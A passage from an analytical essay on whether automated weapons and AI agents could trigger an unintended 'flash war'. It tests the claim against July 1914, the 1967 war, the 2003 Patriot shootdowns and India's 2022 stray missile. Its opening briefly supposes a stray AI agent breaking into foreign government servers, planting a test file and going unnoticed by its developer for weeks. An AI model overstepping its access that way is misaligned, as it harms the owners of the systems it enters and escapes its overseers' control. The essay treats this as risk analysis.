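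A government used to AI-driven espionage will probably mistake a stray agent's intrusion for a deliberate one. But governments have long experience of being spied on, and they don't go to war over it. If Chinese officials had found an American agent in a health statistics portal, they would most likely have assumed it was spying, cleaned the server and complained.

People who worry about flash war can accept all of this and reply that their scenario has not yet been tested. None of these cases took place during a crisis between nuclear rivals, and none is known to have reached military command systems, as the clash in Ruhl's example did. NotPetya came closest, since it reached American and British companies from Russia, but those governments were not expecting a war at the time.

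Suppose that an agent like the one in the Medicare case had broken into a server that schedules fuel for a Chinese naval base during a standoff over the strait. The server's records would show an entry without a password from an American address, a search through the files, and a test file proving that the intruder could plant software there. Officers reading them would reasonably suspect sabotage. If they called Washington, American officials could truthfully deny ordering the intrusion but could not explain it, because the company responsible would not discover it for another seven weeks if it took as long as OpenAI did in 2026. The officers would have time to disconnect the server, as the skeptics would expect. Their leaders would also have to decide whether to believe the denial, and whether to keep their ships in port in the meantime.

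## July 1914 and whether any war has begun by accident

Skeptics who make the political-choice claim are mostly right that people made the decisions that led to war, both in July 1914 and in other wars said to have begun by accident, but it is less clear how much safety this provides. The First World War is the standard example of a war that nobody chose. In the popular version, Europe's armies began to mobilize in July 1914, their railway timetables allowed no pause, and governments that wanted peace could not stop what they had started. A flash war would be much the same, with software in place of trains.

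### The timetable account

On June 28, 1914, an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary accused Serbia of involvement, sent it an ultimatum and, on July 29, shelled Belgrade. By August 4, Germany, Russia, France and Britain had all joined the war.

The timetable account starts from the German war plan. To mobilize, an army called up its reservists and moved them to the frontier by rail, and Germany could do this faster than Russia. The Schlieffen Plan relied on that lead. Most of the German army would go west and defeat France while Russia was still assembling its forces. The plan became less likely to work with each day that Russia prepared and Germany did not. The French also worried about delay, and their chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, told the cabinet on July 31 that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometers of territory for every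 24 hours it waited.

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen, and Barbara Tuchman told a similar story in her best-seller *The Guns of August* (1962). The idea also suited politicians. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister in the second half of the war, said in 1920 that the leaders of 1914 had "glided, or rather staggered and stumbled" into it.

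The military historian Holger Herwig calls the timetable argument specious in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?* (2011). In each capital, a group of no more than about a dozen people decided on war after considering the alternatives. In Berlin it was the Kaiser, the chancellor, the war minister and the chief of the general staff. In Paris it was mostly President Raymond Poincaré. In London the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, led a determined minority that won over a reluctant cabinet. Generals everywhere pressed for speed, but Herwig found that they did not get their way until the politicians had chosen war. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff had asked for war for years, and his government had refused every time.

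The alliances did not draw their members into war automatically. Germany had promised to help Austria-Hungary only against an unprovoked attack. Italy belonged to the same alliance, but it judged that Austria-Hungary was the aggressor and stayed neutral until 1915. Italy's neutrality is probably the best evidence against the idea that the alliances were a doomsday machine, because an automatic mechanism would have taken Italy into the war with its allies.

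One of Herwig's findings should trouble skeptics, though. Tsar Nicholas II and Kaiser Wilhelm II each refused war at some point during the crisis, then changed their minds when their advisers pressed them. The control claim relies on leaders guarding their authority, but both emperors kept their authority and used it to approve a war they had just rejected.

### The night of July 29

Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of international politics, gives the military side more weight. His essay in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, begins with secret measures that the Russian government approved on July 24 and 25 to speed up a later mobilization. The Germans noticed, and on July 28 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of their general staff, warned that Germany's position was getting worse every day.

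The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had thought the Russians were bluffing. On July 29 he learned that they had ordered a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary, and at three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Later that day Russia ordered general mobilization. On July 31 Grey was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, but by then news of the Russian order had ended Berlin's interest in negotiating.

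Trachtenberg largely accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut off a negotiation that would normally have produced an agreement. But he warns against taking this argument too far, because military preparations had also started the negotiation. Bethmann showed little interest in a settlement until he feared a real war. Military preparations impress an opponent only because they are dangerous, and they can either frighten the other side into compromise or convince it to fight now rather than later.

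Others in the same forum think that even this version gives too much weight to the armies' schedules. Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to one limited to Serbia, because Russia would soon be too strong to fight. If so, the order in which the armies mobilized hardly matters.

Historians have argued for a century about how the First World War began, as 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* recounts. Luigi Albertini, an Italian newspaper editor, put the final responsibility on Germany's mobilization plans. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders had planned a war of aggression since December 1912, and by the 1970s this was the orthodox view. The two largest studies published around the centenary, by Christopher Clark and Thomas Otte, spread the responsibility more widely.

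Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) describes the July crisis as "saturated with agency". Its leaders make one reasoned decision after another, and together these decisions produce a war that many of them had not intended. The book can still sound like a return to the accidental reading, mainly because of its title. Clark also calls the leaders "sleepwalkers, watchful but unseeing", a phrase quoted in the Times Higher Education review. In a later review, Herwig objected that the leaders of five major powers are very unlikely to have stumbled into war, and that the sleepwalker image makes Grey as guilty as Austria-Hungary's foreign minister. The objection is fairer as a criticism of the title than of the book.

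None of these recent historians thinks that the armies went to war without orders, so the First World War was not accidental. Whether it was inadvertent, meaning authorized but unwanted at the start, depends mostly on what one believes Berlin intended. If Copeland is right, the war was deliberate, but if Bethmann's telegram was sincere, it was closer to inadvertent, at least for him. Even blaming Germany doesn't settle the question. In lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera lists three versions of the argument that Germany caused the war and classes two as inadvertent, including the view that Germany took a calculated risk that went wrong.

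July 1914 is therefore a poor precedent for machines taking over, but quite a good one for leaders running out of time. By Albertini's estimate, Grey's final offer came six or seven days too late. Leaders also hurried partly because of a mistake. Van Evera (1984) argued that Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short, although machine guns and barbed wire had made defense much stronger. Military planners who wrongly believe that the faster AI system always wins could put their governments under the same pressure.

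### Searching the rest of the record

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey looked for accidental wars among nearly all the wars from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and concluded that there were none. In his view, leaders do intend to fight, though they often fail to foresee how long and bloody a war will be.

In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) apply Blainey's verdict to Taiwan. Both served in the first Trump administration, and they want Washington to worry less about mishaps and more about deterring China. Their best evidence is two deadly incidents. In 1999 an American plane mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter hit an American spy plane. Neither brought a serious possibility of war. Pottinger and Turpin argue that if war did follow such a mishap, it would be because Beijing had decided the time was right and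 was using the mishap as an excuse.

This is a sensible reading of the two incidents, but it is hard to test as a general rule, because a war that broke out after a collision would count as proof that Beijing had wanted one.

Blainey did find an unauthorized war. In September 1931 Japanese army officers captured the Chinese city of Mukden, and went on to take the rest of Manchuria, without permission from the government in Tokyo. Blainey denied that this was an accident, since the officers knew what they were doing. But it is a real exception to the control claim, because the government had not chosen the war and only went along with the conquest afterward. Software that opened fire by mistake would put a government in a similar position, except that the officers meant to keep going and a software error would involve no such intent.

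In *The problem with accidental war* (2023), the political scientist Stephen Quackenbush defines an accidental war as one that breaks out when a crisis spirals out of control, without anyone deciding to fight. He notes that scholars still base theories of deterrence, bargaining and conflict spirals on such wars, even though modern research has discredited their main example, the outbreak of war in 1914.

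In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, introduced by the Center for a New American Security in *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), Erik Lin-Greenberg makes the more cautious claim that truly inadvertent wars are rare. Leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and the United States did not retaliate. In early 2024, a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and that April Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel. Neither attack led to war at the time, although Israel and Iran did go to war the next year.

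The fear of accidental war may itself have helped to prevent one. President Kennedy had read Tuchman's *The Guns of August* and had it in mind during the missile crisis. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls her interpretation mistaken but says it was of considerable value in that crisis. Pottinger and Turpin see only harm in such fears. They suspect China's pilots fly dangerously close to American planes partly because Washington is so afraid of a collision. Both effects could be real. If so, the historical record partly reflects the caution of leaders who believed accidental war was possible, and it would be a less reliable guide to how leaders would act if they stopped believing it.

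### Preemptive and preventive wars

A preemptive war starts when a state attacks because it believes an enemy is about to attack. A false alarm would trigger this decision more easily than any other, so the number of preemptive wars is a rough guide to how often fear of being hit first has led to war. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), found only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors.

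Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, found a much higher figure. He used 79 wars from 1816 to 1997, taken from the Correlates of War project, a standard database of interstate wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths. His best estimate was that 29% of them, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. Other coding rules gave between 19% and 33%.

Most of the difference comes from adding preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects to be in a worse position later, even though no enemy attack is imminent. Lindley's method can't separate these from preemptive wars because the databases have no suitable data on how imminent the threat was. He used existing labels of which states wanted to change the status quo, and counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state that was content with the status quo attacked one that was not.

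Lindley's figure is therefore no reason to doubt Reiter's. It is also no reason to expect flash wars, because a government that fears decline over the next ten years doesn't need to act within minutes.

Another of Lindley's results is worse for the skeptical case. He and a colleague found that states that started wars won 73% of them in the 1800s but only 33% after 1945. He assumes that a state that starts a war and doesn't win it has misjudged something. Some leaders may have had good reasons to fight at poor odds, but the drop is large. The claim that war is a political choice holds even when leaders choose badly.

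### Egypt and Israel in 1967

The best candidate for an inadvertent war is the June 1967 war between Israel and its neighbors. In *Avoiding War* (1991), a collection of research on inadvertent wars edited by the political scientist Alexander George, Janice Gross Stein described the 1967 war as inadvertent, the product of miscalculated escalation. Scheideler's student essay *Inadvertent War* (2013) summarizes her account.

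In early May 1967, neither Egypt nor Israel meant to fight the other. Israel's quarrel was with Syria, and other Arab governments were taunting Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, for staying out of it. Then Soviet officials falsely told Egypt that Israel was planning to attack Syria. Nasser moved troops into the Sinai desert and asked the United Nations to withdraw some of the peacekeepers who stood between the two armies. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, made him choose at once between keeping the whole force and losing it, and the peacekeepers left.

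Confusion in the Egyptian general staff made things worse by leaving units deployed as if to attack. Israel called up its reserves while trying to reassure Egypt that its aims were limited. On May 22 Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, which Israel had long said it would treat as an act of war. The Israeli cabinet put off a decision in late May and voted for war on June 4, and Israel attacked the next morning.

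Leaders on both sides authorized every important step, so this was not an accidental war. It was inadvertent, because neither side wanted or expected it at the start of the crisis. A skeptic can rightly point out that Nasser gambled for prestige, overrated his army and knowingly crossed a line that Israel had drawn. That makes him responsible for the war, but it doesn't show that he wanted one when he first sent troops into Sinai.

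The early mistakes in the 1967 crisis resemble mistakes that software could make. The crisis began with a false warning of an attack, and a badly arranged deployment then made a show of support look like an invasion force. Leaders had about three weeks to correct these errors and did not. This is a reason to doubt that time is enough, though people on both sides of the flash war debate tend to assume that more of it would make leaders safer.

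How leaders use the time also matters. George advised governments in a crisis to slow their military movements and create pauses in which each side could read the other's signals. U Thant's quick answer removed one such pause. Automated forces that respond within a second would leave no pauses unless their owners had built them in.

### Authorized but unwanted

Whether the 1967 war counts against the skeptics depends on how accidental war is defined, so scholars who agree on the facts could still disagree on whether accidental wars exist. Quackenbush's definition excludes the 1967 war because leaders decided to fight. Kapitonenko (2026), in *Mistaken and Accidental Wars*, calls a war accidental if it arises without a clear intention to fight at the outset, often because escalation has gradually got out of control. The 1967 war probably qualifies under that definition.

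Kapitonenko thinks the choice between accidental and deliberate war is misleading. He cites the American strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a rational leader may deliberately create a situation that is partly out of control, hoping the other side will give in first. Such a leader knowingly risks a war without having decided to start one. Russia's early measures in 1914 fit this description, as would a government's decision to send drones into a disputed strait with authority to fire.

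The political scientist Erik Gartzke took the role of chance further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). War is costly for both sides, so two governments that knew each other's strength and determination could agree at once on roughly the settlement that fighting would produce. They fight because they are uncertain and each has reasons to bluff. But governments in disputes that end peacefully are uncertain too. Gartzke concludes that nobody can reliably predict which crises will become wars, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, a war can be fully authorized and still depend on luck. An incident between machines could be the chance event that tips a crisis into war, even if people make every decision that follows.

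### The arithmetic of zero

Even if skeptics are right that no war has ever been accidental, the sample is too small to show that the risk is close to nil. A later version of the Correlates of War list has 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. If a fraction *p* of all such wars were accidental, and each war were an independent draw, the chance of finding no accidental war among 95 would be (1 − *p*)^95. This falls to 5% when *p* is 3.1%, so zero accidental wars out of 95 gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3%.

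If the skeptics are right that no war began by accident in the 210 years from 1816 through 2025, the same method puts an upper bound of about 1.4% on the yearly chance of an accidental war. Over ten years, the bound is 1 − (1 − 0.014)^10, or about 13%.

The bound is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, and much lower risks fit it better. The table shows how likely a clean record would be at different levels of risk.

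| True chance of an accidental war in a year | Chance of at least one in a decade | Chance of none in 210 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 81% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 35% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 5% |
| 3% | 26% | 0.2% |

The record is good evidence against a risk of 3% a year, but it doesn't show whether the risk is 1% or 5% per decade. A government would want to know which, because 5% is a high risk for an event that could kill millions of people.

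A skeptic might prefer to count disputes. Lindley describes a second database of about 2,300 cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. Zero accidental wars in 2,300 disputes gives an upper bound of 0.13% per dispute, or about one in 770. There were about twelve such disputes a year, so the annual upper bound is about 1.6%, close to the earlier figure. Counting disputes therefore provides no new information about the risk in a given year.

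A better argument for a lower figure is that wars between states have become less common. Mueller (2021), in *War is on the Rocks*, counted only four in the previous 30 years. At that rate, if at most 3% of wars are accidental, the upper bound falls to about 4% a decade. But Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine eight months after Mueller's article appeared, so his count may reflect a lull more than a lasting change.

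The definition of inadvertent war matters more than any of these refinements. If 1914 and 1967 both count, the record has two such wars in 210 years, which implies about a 9% chance of at least one in a decade. Here 9% is the central estimate, not the upper bound. Some historians would reject 1914, which would cut the figure to about 5%. But the First World War killed an estimated twenty million people, so its classification matters far more than the change in the number of wars suggests.

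### Whether the past can include machines

People who take flash war seriously can object to the whole calculation. For most of those 210 years, no machine could attack without a person's order, so no machine could have started a war. Nobody would estimate the risk of plane crashes from the years before airplanes. The relevant years are those in which two rivals with automated forces face each other in a crisis, and there have been hardly any. Even five such years without a war would leave an upper bound of 45% a year, which is too high to be informative.

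Critics of the skeptical case can add that people often kept mechanical faults from causing harm, as in 1983, when a Soviet officer decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. The absence of accidental wars while people made such decisions is weak evidence that systems without them would be as safe.

This is a good objection to using the historical record for the first steps of a flash war, in which machines make contact, attack by mistake and reply automatically. Skeptics answer that someone must still decide to keep fighting, because drones run out of missiles and someone has to send more. The past is useful evidence about that decision, since leaders have often had to respond to shooting that nobody at the top had ordered. Soviet commanders in Cuba, for example, shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and both governments chose not to let it lead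 to war.

The dispute database gives a rough measure of how often leaders go to war. The 79 wars up to 1997 were about 3.4% of its 2,300 disputes. If each of the four earlier steps had a 70% chance in a severe crisis and the last had a 3.4% chance, all five would happen in about 0.8% of such crises, or one in 120.

The 3.4% figure could be too low for a clash between drones, because many of the disputes were only threats or shows of force, and leaders whose sailors have died are probably more willing to fight. It could also be too high. Some of the disputes became wars because one side had wanted a war from the beginning, which would not be true of a clash that software began by mistake.

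The skeptics' answer also assumes that the machines' part of the fighting will be small. The Correlates of War threshold for a war is 1,000 battle deaths. An American aircraft carrier has about 5,000 people aboard, so automated forces that sank one could pass the threshold within minutes, before any leader had decided anything. People would still decide whether to keep fighting, as the skeptics say, but the war would in effect have begun. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist who studied how wars grow, said in Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?* that the deadliest wars result from "a series of decisions by people who don't want to stop fighting". He thought this made them more ordinary than most people suppose, and more dangerous.

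## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the stray Indian missile of 2022

Skeptics' best evidence for the tactical claim is that automatic air and missile defenses have killed people by mistake without starting a war. This evidence is weaker because most of the dead were allies or civilians, whose governments had little wish or power to hit back. The accident that came closest to testing two hostile nuclear powers was in March 2022, when India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, but that missile had hardly any autonomy.

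### How automatic defenses work

Patriot is the US Army's main defense against aircraft and missiles. CSIS's *Patriot* describes a typical battery as a radar, a control station and several launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by its speed, height and path and shows it to the crew as an icon. The system also sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a check known as identification friend or foe (IFF). An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy or may have broken equipment. The crew then applies its rules of engagement, the orders on when it may shoot.

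Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator is therefore in the loop in the first mode and on the loop in the second. In both modes, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight.

Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers, goes through the same steps over a larger area. Its crew can set rules in advance for what it may attack without further approval, such as any object that approaches the ship low and very fast. Close-in guns such as the Navy's Phalanx are the last defense and the most automatic. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 meters per second covers the gun's range of about 1.5 km in five seconds, so the crew's main decision is when to switch the gun on.

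The tactical claim is strongest for these guns because they can do little harm beyond their 1.5 km range, while a Patriot missile can destroy an aircraft dozens of kilometers away.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer once told him that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies. Patriot covers the lower sky, which is full of friendly aircraft in wartime. Hawley considered the borrowed logic too "brittle" for those conditions, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly.

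The Army at first told its units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to manage each shot. The Army left the war very pleased with Patriot, then cut crews' training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble. Twelve years later, a member of the team investigating the accidents in Iraq told him that the paper had predicted everything.

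### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait

Shortly before three in the morning on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the identification friend-or-foe (IFF) signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

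According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), several faults had combined. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. The software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fit the definition.

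The crew had followed their rules. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

A person approved this attack, but that did not help because the crew had no information about the aircraft beyond what the software had. Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, but this crew's orders and missing equipment left them few ways to check.

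After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put launchers on standby to prevent another accident, but this precaution helped to cause one. Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing fire at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. According to Hawley, the officer did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew toward the false track, used its own seeker to find an American F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

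In the same campaign, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one. Of these accidents, this one came closest to two armed systems threatening each other by mistake, but it did not escalate.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over 30 days, so the error rate was about 0.005% per flight. But because there were so few real targets, the two errors made up two of eleven engagements, or 18%.

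The proportion would be worse in a crisis before any fighting, because there would be no real targets and every shot an automatic defense fired would be a mistake. If 200 aircraft a day flew within reach of such defenses during a month-long standoff over the strait, the chance of at least one mistaken shootdown would be about 25% at the 2003 rate. The true figure would probably be much lower, since few commanders would leave their batteries free to fire for a month before a war, but a state that expected a surprise missile attack might.

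After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' fire, took away their authority to shoot, even in self-defense. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a distant headquarters to approve each shot. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. The Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, training was not much longer, crews still moved on before they became proficient, and tests still revealed the same kinds of error. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot shot down a Ukrainian F-16 in August 2024.

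The 2003 case gives some support to the control claim, because senior officers soon took back authority they had delegated to crews and machines. But they could do this at little risk because the enemy had few missiles left. Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people.

The Patriot case is worse for the predictability claim. The Army did not want an unpredictable weapon, but it had one and trusted it, even though one of its own experts had described in writing what was likely to go wrong.

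### The missile that landed in Pakistan

At 6:43 p.m. Pakistani time on March 9, 2022, Pakistan's air force picked up a fast object about 100 km inside India. It flew southwest, turned toward Pakistan, crossed the border three minutes later and crashed at 6:50 near the town of Mian Channu, 124 km inside the country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) concludes from the object's speed and range that it was very likely a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It damaged some property but hurt nobody, and Pakistani officers said it was certainly unarmed.

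A BrahMos missile is not an autonomous weapon, because people choose where it goes. But it apparently has no self-destruct mechanism, and once the stray missile had launched, India's officers had no more control over it than a supervisor has over a runaway drone.

India said nothing publicly for two days, and its officers did not use the hotline between the two armies. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), which relies on unnamed sources, reported that the air force instead shut down its missile systems in case another one launched. Pakistan announced the incident on March 10, and on March 11 India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

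That explanation changed in August, when the Indian air force dismissed three officers and blamed the launch on their departure from standard procedures, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). In March 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box, as Editorji reported in *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). Samaa TV added that a convoy commander had failed to have the connectors detached before the launcher moved. It is unclear how this fits with earlier statements by Indian defense sources that a launch would require someone to bypass the safety locks and enter launch codes.

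Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down. Its officers explained that wartime measures differ from peacetime ones. Pakistan stopped all flights for nearly six hours and reportedly kept frontline bases and strike aircraft on alert until March 14. Bloomberg's sources said the country had also prepared a similar missile to strike India, but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was amiss.

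In *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, published by War on the Rocks, the political scientist Christopher Clary cites reports that Pakistan considered retaliating until its officers found no meaningful damage at the crash site. If that is right, Pakistan's restraint depended partly on where the missile happened to fall. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the crisis would certainly have escalated if anyone had been hurt. That is probably too strong, since the mistaken American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade killed three people and did not lead to war.

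The Wire (2023) reported that a lawyer for India's government told the Delhi High Court that the missile "could have led to a situation of war". He was defending the dismissal of one of the officers, so he had a reason to stress how bad the mistake was.

Pakistan's information was also poor. Indian officials said the launch took place near Ambala, about 175 km from where Pakistan first reported the missile, and disputed Pakistan's map of the route. Pakistani officers thought the missile had been heading for an Indian firing range before it turned. A program inferring India's intentions from that track might have started with the wrong launch site and the wrong target.

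The BrahMos accident followed the five steps to a flash war as far as an attack that India's commanders did not want. It stopped there because Pakistan had no system that would fire back automatically, and its leaders chose not to retaliate. A skeptic can count this as strong evidence for the political-choice claim, but it is weaker evidence about how a crisis would go if machines could fire back.

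### The airliner over the Persian Gulf

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655, which killed many more people, shows how much the victim's position matters. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the Airbus on its way from Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

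The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing along a normal route, but crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship, and the captain approved the launch. The US Navy's inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their screens. In the Patriot cases, by contrast, the software was wrong and people believed it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defenses and the people who operate them, discusses both the Aegis and Patriot cases. Together they are a reason not to assume that a person in the loop makes a weapon safe.

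Iran's government called the attack deliberate and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

Iran did not go to war with the United States over the airliner, although American and Iranian forces had already fought a day-long naval battle that April. Iran was exhausted after nearly eight years of war with Iraq, and about two weeks after the shootdown it accepted a UN ceasefire. Some historians think the shootdown helped to persuade its leaders that the United States was about to enter the war on Iraq's side. If so, a tactical error had the strategic effect of hastening peace.

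Iran did not accept that the incident was an accident. The incident stayed contained mainly because Iran was too weak to do much about it, and a rival of equal strength would have had more choices. This is a problem for the idea that accidents stay small because victims accept them as accidents.

### Why the accidents did not spread

Each case involved only one or two missiles, which made an accident easier to believe. A government planning a surprise attack on a nuclear-armed neighbor would be unlikely to begin with one unarmed missile. The other side would not have that reassurance if a swarm malfunctioned.

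Pakistan and Britain also had time to find out what had happened. The BrahMos flew for less than seven minutes, hardly enough to organize a defense, but after the crash nothing forced Pakistan to answer quickly, since one missile had not threatened its ability to retaliate later. Its officers could examine the wreckage first. The British could hold an inquiry with full American cooperation because their own allies had shot down the Tornado.

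Pakistan accepted that the launch was probably a mistake, but many Pakistanis had doubts. In *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected India's "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation. The government asked whether rogue elements had fired the missile. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, considered whether India had fired on purpose to see what Pakistan would do, and suggested that Pakistan might launch on warning next time. These reactions followed a launch that, according to Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022), happened in a time of relative calm.

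### How a small error could have a strategic effect

People who take flash war seriously can argue that the next accident may involve more weapons, a worse target or a worse moment, even if none of these accidents came close to causing war.

The argument that an accident could involve many weapons together starts from software. Scharre argued in 2016 that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once, because people judge the same situation differently. Copies of one program lack this protection. Suppose that each of 40 batteries has a one in 1,000 chance of a wrong shot on a given night. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more batteries misfire is less than one in a billion billion. If a single cause would set them all off, the chance that all 40 misfire is one in 1,000. The average number of wrong shots is 0.04 a night in both cases, so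 a military that looked only at average error rates would miss the difference. Its rival would notice, because losing 40 aircraft in one night looks deliberate in a way that losing one does not.

The Patriot record suggests that such a failure is harder to cause than it sounds. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in the region, and presumably more than one used the same overly broad definition of a missile. Only one shot down a Tornado, because the error also required a failed transponder, missing codes and a particular descent. A shared fault makes weapons fail together only if something triggers it everywhere at once. A bad software update, false data on a shared network, or an enemy who had learned how to fool the sensors could do that.

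Mobility also matters. A Patriot battery can shoot down aircraft that come within reach, but it doesn't search for them. A radar-hunting munition such as the Israeli Harpy cannot return, so launching one is already a decision to attack. Scharre pointed out that an autonomous drone can return, so a government might send one, armed and free to fire, to patrol a disputed area before any fighting, potentially delegating to it the decision to start hostilities.

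The line between defense and attack is less firm than this suggests. Altmann and Sauer note that some automatic systems can already fire at the source of incoming fire. Firing back at a mortar is a local matter, but a similar system for cruise missiles could have fired back at India within minutes of the mistaken launch, before anyone had seen the crash site.

A stray missile could also hit a sensitive target. Haque (2022), in *India's 'errant' missile and Aman Ki Asha*, puts the crash about 60 km short of a Pakistani air base, one or two minutes' flight for a BrahMos. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the missile may have been following a wartime route without a final target. An armed missile that struck a nuclear storage site or a command center would have left Pakistan less able to judge what was happening and more afraid of losing its ability to retaliate.

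India and Pakistan would not have agreed on whether the missile was nuclear-capable. Indian analysts maintain that India's cruise missiles are non-nuclear, and the US Air Force's intelligence center lists the BrahMos as conventional, but an unnamed Pakistani official called it nuclear-capable. The Stimson Center observes that deterrence depends as much on what an enemy believes about a weapon as on what the weapon can do.

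This route still requires bad luck, since a stray missile is unlikely to hit one of a country's few nuclear or command sites. The risk is higher if militaries load real targets for exercises, as some reports suggested India had done. Clary recommends that guidance systems target empty places such as the Thar desert by default, which would be cheap and would not weaken either side.

A crisis is the most worrying condition because it affects all the others. Clary compares the launch with February 2019, when a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, India bombed a site in Pakistan, and Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. India reportedly threatened to fire missiles if Pakistan harmed him. A BrahMos that crossed the border that week would have looked like India carrying out its threat, and Pakistan's wartime rules for air defense might have applied.

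Crises also make accidents more likely. On February 27, 2019, at the height of that confrontation, an Indian air defense missile shot down an Indian helicopter near Srinagar, killing six airmen and a civilian. In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defense crew expecting a counterattack shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Neither accident gave the other side a reason to retaliate, but both are evidence that crews make mistakes in the conditions where mistakes are most dangerous.

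In May 2025, during four days of fighting, India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. A Pakistani government adviser, Rana Sanaullah, later said that the military had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos heading for one base carried a nuclear warhead. He had reason to exaggerate, and the two governments still agreed to a ceasefire on May 10, as the RAND researchers would expect of leaders. But the episode makes the 2022 accident a less reassuring precedent. Pakistani officers who detect a single BrahMos in a future crisis will remember the deliberate strikes, and India took two days to explain the accidental launch in 2022.

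## The Soviet Perimeter system and human control of nuclear launch

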